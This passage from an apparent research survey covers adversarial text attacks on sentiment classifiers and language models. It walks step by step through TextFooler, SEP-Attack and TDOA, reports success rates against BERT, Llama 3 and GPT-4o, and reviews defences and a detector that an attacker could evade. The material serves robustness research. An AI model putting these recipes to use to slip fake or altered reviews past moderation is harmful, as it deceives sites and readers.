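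In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked 26,600 replacements from 4,140 successful PWWS attacks without human raters, mostly to find out whether each new word was a synonym in the sense the sentence required. Only about 20% of the replacements matched that sense. Another 75% were synonyms for some other sense, and most of the rest were different forms of the same word.

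Counter-fitted embeddings did worse. On average, 0.22 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, and 27 had no listed relation to the word. These counts come from news stories, and they depend on WordNet being complete and on a program that guesses which sense a writer meant. A word missing from WordNet's list may still be a harmless substitute in a review, but most of the replacements are clearly not synonyms.

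Chiang and Lee also found that automatic checks miss many changes in meaning and grammatical errors. Swapping words for their antonyms lowered a standard measure of sentence similarity about as much as swapping them for synonyms. When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors. The stricter TextFooler relied on LanguageTool, so its 13.9% success on IMDB may include ungrammatical texts. But Hauser and colleagues object that it requires such high similarity that it rejects many substitutions people accept. The share of IMDB reviews that can be attacked with fully acceptable edits could therefore be lower or higher than 13.9%.

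### Three faults and who minds them

An edited review can go wrong by changing sentiment, by breaking the grammar or by looking as though someone has tampered with it. The faults often occur separately, as in these TextFooler edits from Morris and colleagues:

| Original | Edited | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| "a story powerful enough" | "a story pompous enough" | changed sentiment |
| "A grating, emaciated flick" | "A grates, lanky flick" | bad grammar |
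| "Great character interaction" | "Gargantuan character interaction" | visible tampering |

If the edits change the sentiment people read in a review, the attack fails for anyone who needs readers to get the original message. A disappointed viewer who wants to get a negative review past a filter gains nothing if people read it as praise. The change in sentiment also spoils an accuracy test that involves no attacker.

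Bad grammar matters where readers expect polished writing. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker, and a distributor who alters professional critics' reviews would have the same problem. It matters much less in an anonymous viewer's review. LanguageTool found an average of 10.8 errors in the IMDB reviews that Mozes and colleagues used, before any attack, though some were probably there because the texts had lost their apostrophes. The average rose only slightly after the genetic attack (11.1) and TextFooler (11.7), but reached 15.0 after BAE.

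Visible tampering matters when someone who suspects it will act, such as a moderator who removes fake reviews or a critic who recognises a doctored quotation. It matters little to people who share illegal copies of documents or watch pirated boxing matches, both examples from Morris and colleagues. But moderators couldn't rely on suspicion alone. If they judged as the participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey did, they would remove about a fifth of the genuine reviews along with the altered ones.

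### Does unnatural text count?

Someone who only wants to find a classifier's faults can argue that awkward wording doesn't matter. People understood that the sleep-inducing film was bad even with "neatest" in the review. A classifier that changes its prediction because of that one word gives it too much weight, and might make the same mistake when a real reviewer uses "neatest" sarcastically. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the field, partly supports this argument. It accepts edits that people can easily spot, but only when the purpose is to make the model more robust.

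Hauser and colleagues argue that the attacks succeed mainly by "feeding poor data to the model". Any classifier will make errors on text unlike its training data, and the number of such errors does not measure how well it handles real reviews. Chiang and Lee likewise consider these examples unreasonable inputs and therefore unsuitable for measuring vulnerability.

To support their case, Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of the training texts in which they had replaced random words with loosely similar ones. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp fell from 90.5% to 29.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.1%. They see this as a sign that BERT had simply lacked exposure to such text. But the result also supports the other side, since training on odd substitutions can evidently make a model more robust. Training on the attacks' own output may be less useful. Morris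 and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to the MR training set, which slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews and made no significant difference to robustness.

If readers can still recognise the sentiment of a clumsy edited review, a classifier that mislabels it has made an error. A changed prediction doesn't show an error when the edits have reversed the review's sentiment or left nonsense that has no correct label. Even when the errors are real, a high attack success rate doesn't show that the classifier will often meet such text, or that an attacker could use it where people are checking.

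### No readers for deletions and duplications

All these studies concern replaced words. None tested how people read reviews with missing stop words or doubled words, and Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that readers may react differently to insertions and deletions. The closest substitute for such a test is the ChatGPT check of reviews shortened by InputReduction, whose deletions were not limited to stop words.

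The claim that DelStop and Dup preserve a review's label therefore rests on the judgement of the researchers who wrote the rules. For sentiment they are probably right in most cases, at least with the five-word stop list. Whether readers would notice the tampering is less certain. A reader can spot "funny funny" without having seen the original, though many would take it for a typing error or for emphasis.

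## Pretrained and large language models as the classifier

Most of the classifiers in the certification experiments were small networks that learned sentiment from one collection of reviews. A pretrained transformer such as BERT is first trained on a large amount of general text, then fine-tuned on labelled reviews. A large language model may not need fine-tuning, because the user can put a review in the prompt and ask for one of a list of labels. The training text for either kind of model contains far more ways of expressing an opinion than a set of 25,000 reviews, so a synonym might be less likely to cause a wrong prediction.

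### TextFooler and BERT

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2020, became a standard attack on fine-tuned transformers. It needs the classifier's confidence as well as its label, and it works as follows:

1. It removes each word in turn and submits the shortened review to the classifier. The more the confidence in the correct label falls, the more important the word.
2. It sorts the words by importance and leaves out the stop words.
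3. Starting with the most important word, it looks up the nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. It discards those with a different part of speech and those that make the whole text too dissimilar by an automatic measure.
4. It tries the remaining candidates. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. If not, it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word.

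Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "A dull film with one funny scene" is negative. Deleting "dull" lowers the confidence to 45%, while deleting "funny" raises it to 96%, so the attack tries to replace "dull" first. The confidence is 88% with "boring" and 70% with "bland", but it falls to 40% with "blunt", which changes the label to positive. The attack succeeds if "blunt" passes the similarity check, even though "blunt" is a synonym of "dull" when describing a knife, not a film.

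Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, ran TextFooler against the 12-layer BERT-base on 1,000 IMDB test reviews, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 10.3%. BERT-ATTACK lowered it to 5.8%, and TextBugger, which can also misspell words, to 5.3%. In 2019, Jia and colleagues used the genetic attack to cut an ordinary CNN's accuracy from 89% to 7.9%. The attacks differ, but there is little sign that pretraining protected BERT.

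Bouri and colleagues also propose a defence, the Attention-Regularized Transformer (ART), which calculates the same kind of sensitivity limits for attention as the growth bound matrix does for simpler networks. Training then minimises

(1 − λ) × (ordinary loss) + λ × (sum of all the limits),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The table compares the result with normal training and two older defences:

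| Defence for BERT | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| SAFER | 93.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Text-CRS | 91.5% | 84.4% | not given | not given |
| ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |

ART keeps nearly all of BERT's clean accuracy and withstands most of the attacks. Its lead over Text-CRS is only nine reviews in a thousand, which could be chance, but it classifies a review in one pass through the network, whereas Text-CRS takes a vote over many randomly altered copies. These accuracies were measured under particular attacks, so accuracy could be much lower if every allowed change were tried.

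SAFER's 39.5% is far below the 87.35% certified accuracy that Ye and colleagues reported for BERT. Both figures can be correct because the certificate covers only substitutes with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word, while TextFooler, as usually run, accepts substitutes with much lower similarity.

### From DistilBERT to Llama 3

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, attacked six pretrained models in the same way, which makes them easier to compare. DistilBERT and DeBERTa are relatives of BERT, while GPT-2, GPT-Neo, T5 and Llama 3 can generate text.

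The attack replaces words with WordNet synonyms and may change any number of them. For each chosen word, it tries the synonyms until one changes the label, and otherwise keeps the most damaging. The greedy version ranks words much as TextFooler does. These are its results on 1,000 texts from each collection, with accuracy under attack worked out from the published success rates:

| Model | IMDB, clean | IMDB, under attack | Rotten Tomatoes, clean | Rotten Tomatoes, under attack |
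|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92% | 1% | 83% | 18% |
| DeBERTa | 94% | 28% | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-2 | 94% | 9% | 85% | 4% |
| GPT-Neo | 93% | 2% | 84% | 4% |
| T5 | 90% | 1% | 89% | 9% |
| Llama 3 | 92% | 2% | not tested | not tested |

Llama 3, the newest of the six models, did no better against the attack on IMDB than the far smaller DistilBERT. The attack on Llama 3 changed an average of 7% of the words in a review, or about 15 words in a review of typical length. Belde and colleagues conclude that the relatives of BERT are the easiest to attack, but DeBERTa, one of those relatives, was clearly the hardest to attack on IMDB. It lost that advantage on the short texts from Rotten Tomatoes.

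Some of these failures are probably not errors, because the attack has no limit on the number of edits and does not check which sense of a word the reviewer meant. PWWS also takes its synonyms from WordNet, and readers rejected the original label for about a quarter of its edited texts. Belde and colleagues had no readers check their edited texts, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Hybrid Select and Dynamic Select are mainly meant to save queries. The greedy attack needs one query per word before its first substitution. An older method, BinarySelect, removes half the review at a time and continues searching in the half that matters more. It reaches a single word of a 200-word review after about 16 queries, but it can overlook an important word in the other half. Hybrid Select divides the text into several parts, or into sentences, until the part it is searching is short, then tests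 the remaining words individually. Dynamic Select chooses the number of parts according to the length of the text, based on what worked best on a separate set of texts.

Against DistilBERT on IMDB, one sentence-based version used 362 queries per successful attack, 15% fewer than the greedy attack's 425. The advertised saving of about a quarter is relative to BinarySelect, which used 484. Against Llama 3, the same version needed 454 queries, slightly more than the greedy attack's 430. The success rates barely differ, with two exceptions. Hybrid Select raised the rate on GPT-2 from 90% to at least 98%, but one combined version did much worse on both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

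### When the model gives only a label

All the attacks described so far rely on confidence scores, but a user of a commercial language model may receive only the word "negative". If removing "dull" lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 60%, the answer is still "negative", and the attacker can't tell how close the edit came to succeeding.

One solution is to substitute enough words to change the label, then restore original words as long as the label stays wrong. CE Attack prompts the language model for its confidence. A third approach is to build the attack on surrogates, other classifiers whose scores the attacker can see, in the hope that the target also misclassifies the finished text.

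*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four surrogates. To attack BERT, for example, it uses ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN. It weights the surrogates' predictions in several ways and, for each weighting, replaces words with the synonyms that most reduce the weighted confidence in the correct label. It deliberately makes too many changes, then undoes the least useful ones until the text is within a fixed distance of the original. To predict which texts the target will also misclassify, it swaps a few more words in each and checks that the surrogates' confidence stays low. It sends the ten best texts to the target, and the attack succeeds if the target mislabels any of them.

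The next table gives approximate accuracies under this attack, again calculated from success rates. The main tests used 500 texts from each collection. Liu and colleagues tested the language models only on news stories and Yelp reviews, which are about businesses, not films.

| Model | Reviews | Clean | Under SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MR | 96.7% | 29% |
| BERT | IMDB | 90.9% | 1% |
| BERT trained on HotFlip's edits | IMDB | 89.6% | 13% |
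| BERT | Yelp | 97.1% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yelp | 94.2% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | Yelp | 93.6% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yelp | 95.0% | 34% |

The language models were more robust than BERT on Yelp, but each still lost about two thirds or more of its correct answers. Part of their advantage may come from the surrogates, which are more like BERT than like a large language model. An attacker using a surrogate more like these models might do better.

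The MR results call for some caution. A CNN in the same experiments reached 94.6% clean accuracy on MR, while the CNN that Singh and colleagues trained for GAversary reached only 76.83%. Overlap between the training and test sentences could explain the difference.

The query limit also affects comparisons with other attacks. With 100 queries, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 7.1% of IMDB reviews in these tests, compared with about 89% in the experiments of Bouri and colleagues. TextFooler can use up 100 queries before it finishes ranking the words of a long review, so the lower figure is a poor measure of how well BERT resists synonyms.

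*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on SST-5, the five-label version of the Stanford treebank. The attack, TDOA, first has the target label 50 texts. It sorts these texts and their labels into three groups and trains a surrogate to predict the group. For each new sentence, it finds the group furthest away in meaning and replaces words with synonyms that push the surrogate's prediction towards that group. It stops when the prediction changes or when an automatic similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts, falls to 0.94.

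With one query per sentence, TDOA changed GPT-4o's label for 32.0% of sentences and GPT-4.1's for 50.8%. With five edited versions to try, it changed 56.1% and 80.7%. CE Attack changed 55.6% and 66.8%, using an average of 12 queries on GPT-4o and 16 on GPT-4.1. The published GPT-4.1 results for two other label-only attacks match those for a different dataset in every column, probably because of a copying error.

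These percentages are not comparable with success rates for two-label classification, because a change from "negative" to "very negative" counts as a success and changes are measured from the model's first answer, whether or not it was correct. Measuring from the first answer also means the percentages can't be converted into accuracy under attack.

Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the attack. A language model can give different answers to the same borderline sentence, or to two harmless rewordings of it. If each version independently had a 10% chance of changing the answer, at least one of five versions would change it for 41% of sentences. A test with random synonyms would show how much of the 80.7% is due to the careful choice of edits.

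As one defence, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each edited sentence before classification, which should remove most unnatural wording. TDOA's one-query success rate fell only from 32.0% to 26.5% on GPT-4o and from 50.8% to 44.3% on GPT-4.1. This also suggests that many of the edits may have really shifted the sentiment by one step, or that the five-way labels may have been unstable to begin with.

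GPT-4.1, the newest model in any of these attacks, dates from April 2025 and is well behind the models available in October 2026. We can't tell from these results whether newer models are more robust. The fall in attack success from BERT to the language models on Yelp is mildly encouraging, but Llama 3's 2% on IMDB is not.

### Random edits and chosen edits

Many robustness tests of language models apply edits at random or by a fixed rule, then measure the average loss of accuracy. The loss is often small, but the same kind of edit may reduce accuracy more when an adversary chooses where to make it.

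In the earlier example of a review with 384 edited versions, a classifier that got four wrong averaged 99% accuracy but failed the exhaustive test. A hundred random attempts would find an error about 65% of the time. An attack that uses the classifier's confidence scores usually needs fewer attempts, because it can build on edits that almost worked. In tests by Ren and colleagues, random synonyms lowered accuracy far less than the ones PWWS chose from the same source.

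Average accuracy can also hide errors that random edits cause. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes tests in which swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", left models' accuracy on a set of science questions almost unchanged. Yet around fifty answers changed for each model, and the new mistakes and accidental corrections nearly cancelled out. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and random edits make 25 of those labels wrong but correct 25 of the 80 wrong ones. Accuracy is still 92%, but an adversary who wants wrong labels can use only the 25 harmful edits and leave the other reviews unchanged.

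Testing with random edits can show that a classifier is fragile, but not that it is robust. Each error on a correctly labelled review proves that S(x) contains at least one harmful edit, as long as the edit kept the sentiment.

This matters most for deletion and duplication. The attacks on pretrained models described above all replace words, apart from TextBugger's misspellings, and none deletes stop words or duplicates words to change the label. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) tests both edits on models whose internal numbers are stored with less precision to save memory, but it applies them at fixed intensities of 4 and 16 rather than searching for the most damaging deletion or duplication. The closest test of chosen duplications on a transformer is still the one Zhang and colleagues ran for ARC-Tran, on a one-layer network.

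A greedy attack already ranks words by removing each one and recording the classifier's response, so a small deletion test would need no extra queries. Counting how often the label changes when the removed word is a stop word would give the exhaustive accuracy for DelStop with a budget of one. Published success rates include only the substitutions made after this ranking.

### Detecting replaced words

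A site could also try to recognise edited reviews and set them aside. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, do this with part of ELECTRA, a pretrained model that learned to spot words that another program had replaced. The detector needs no examples of attacks and no access to the inside of the sentiment classifier:

1. ELECTRA estimates, for each word, the probability that it is a replacement.
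2. The program hides the most suspicious words behind a mask.
3. The sentiment classifier scores the review with and without the mask.
4. If the confidence in the predicted label changes by more than a set amount, the program flags the review.

Suppose the classifier is 60% confident that the review with "neatest" in place of "dullest" is positive, but only 15% confident once the mask covers "neatest". The detector squares the difference, which gives 0.45² = 0.2025. An unedited review for which the classifier's confidence drops from 95% to 90% scores 0.0025. A threshold of 0.05 would flag the edited review and pass the other.

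Some earlier detectors search for the words that most affect the prediction, as an attacker does. Zhu and colleagues point out that the attacker ranks words by their effect on the correct label, while the detector has only the edited review and the wrong label. The words that best support the wrong label may therefore be ones the reviewer wrote rather than ones the attacker changed.

Zhu and colleagues assume that a successful attack is fragile, because its edits usually push the review barely past the point where the label changes. They also assume that hiding a few words of an ordinary review makes little difference. The second assumption seems less safe for single sentences, where one word may express all of the sentiment. Hiding "charming" in "A charming film" would change any good classifier's confidence, so the method may mistake the sentence for an attack if ELECTRA flags that word.

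RTD-Guard would do little against stop-word deletion, since a missing word leaves nothing to mask. It might flag a duplicated word, but ELECTRA's training did not include those. The detector also needs confidence scores, so a site that gets only labels from a commercial language model could not use it in this form. An attacker who knows about the detector could search for substitutions that evade it, and these would be harder to detect than the output of existing attacks.

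### One name, several edits

Results on different models are hard to combine when studies use the same name for different edits. Tran gives the example of "typos", which may refer to different changes in two studies. The perturber library, released in October 2026, is meant to solve this by giving 68 edits fixed definitions. The same text, settings and random seed produce the same edited text, except with edits that call a language model.

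The definitions differ from those in earlier work even for the simple edits to movie reviews:

| Edit | Source | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Zhang and colleagues (2020) | removes "and", "the", "a", "to" or "of" |
| Deletion | *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* | removes mainly filler words, such as "and", "also" and "actually" |
| Deletion | Tran | removes stop words but keeps question, negation and logic words |
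| Repetition | Zhang and colleagues (2020) | writes a word twice in a row |
| Repetition | Tran | stretches the letters of a word |
| Synonym | Belde and colleagues | uses the WordNet synonym that does most damage |
| Synonym | Tran | uses a WordNet synonym for the sense the word has in context |

For example, in the sentence "The film is not so funny", Zhang and colleagues' rule lets the adversary delete only "The". The library's rule would probably leave "film not funny", which is poor English but keeps the negation. Word duplication can produce "The film is not so so funny", while the library's version of repetition gives "The film is not sooo funny". A classifier could get one of these right and another wrong, and a single figure for "repetition" would not show which edit caused the error.

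A fixed definition doesn't guarantee that an edit is harmless either. Tran used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to compare texts before and after editing, and it rated the library's word-level edits as keeping the meaning 74% of the time. That test used only six original texts, none chosen to represent movie reviews, and the word-level group also includes typing errors and split words.

The library returns one edited text at a time, not the whole set S(x). Researchers who use it to study attacks would still have to state how many edits the adversary may combine and which settings and random seeds it may try.
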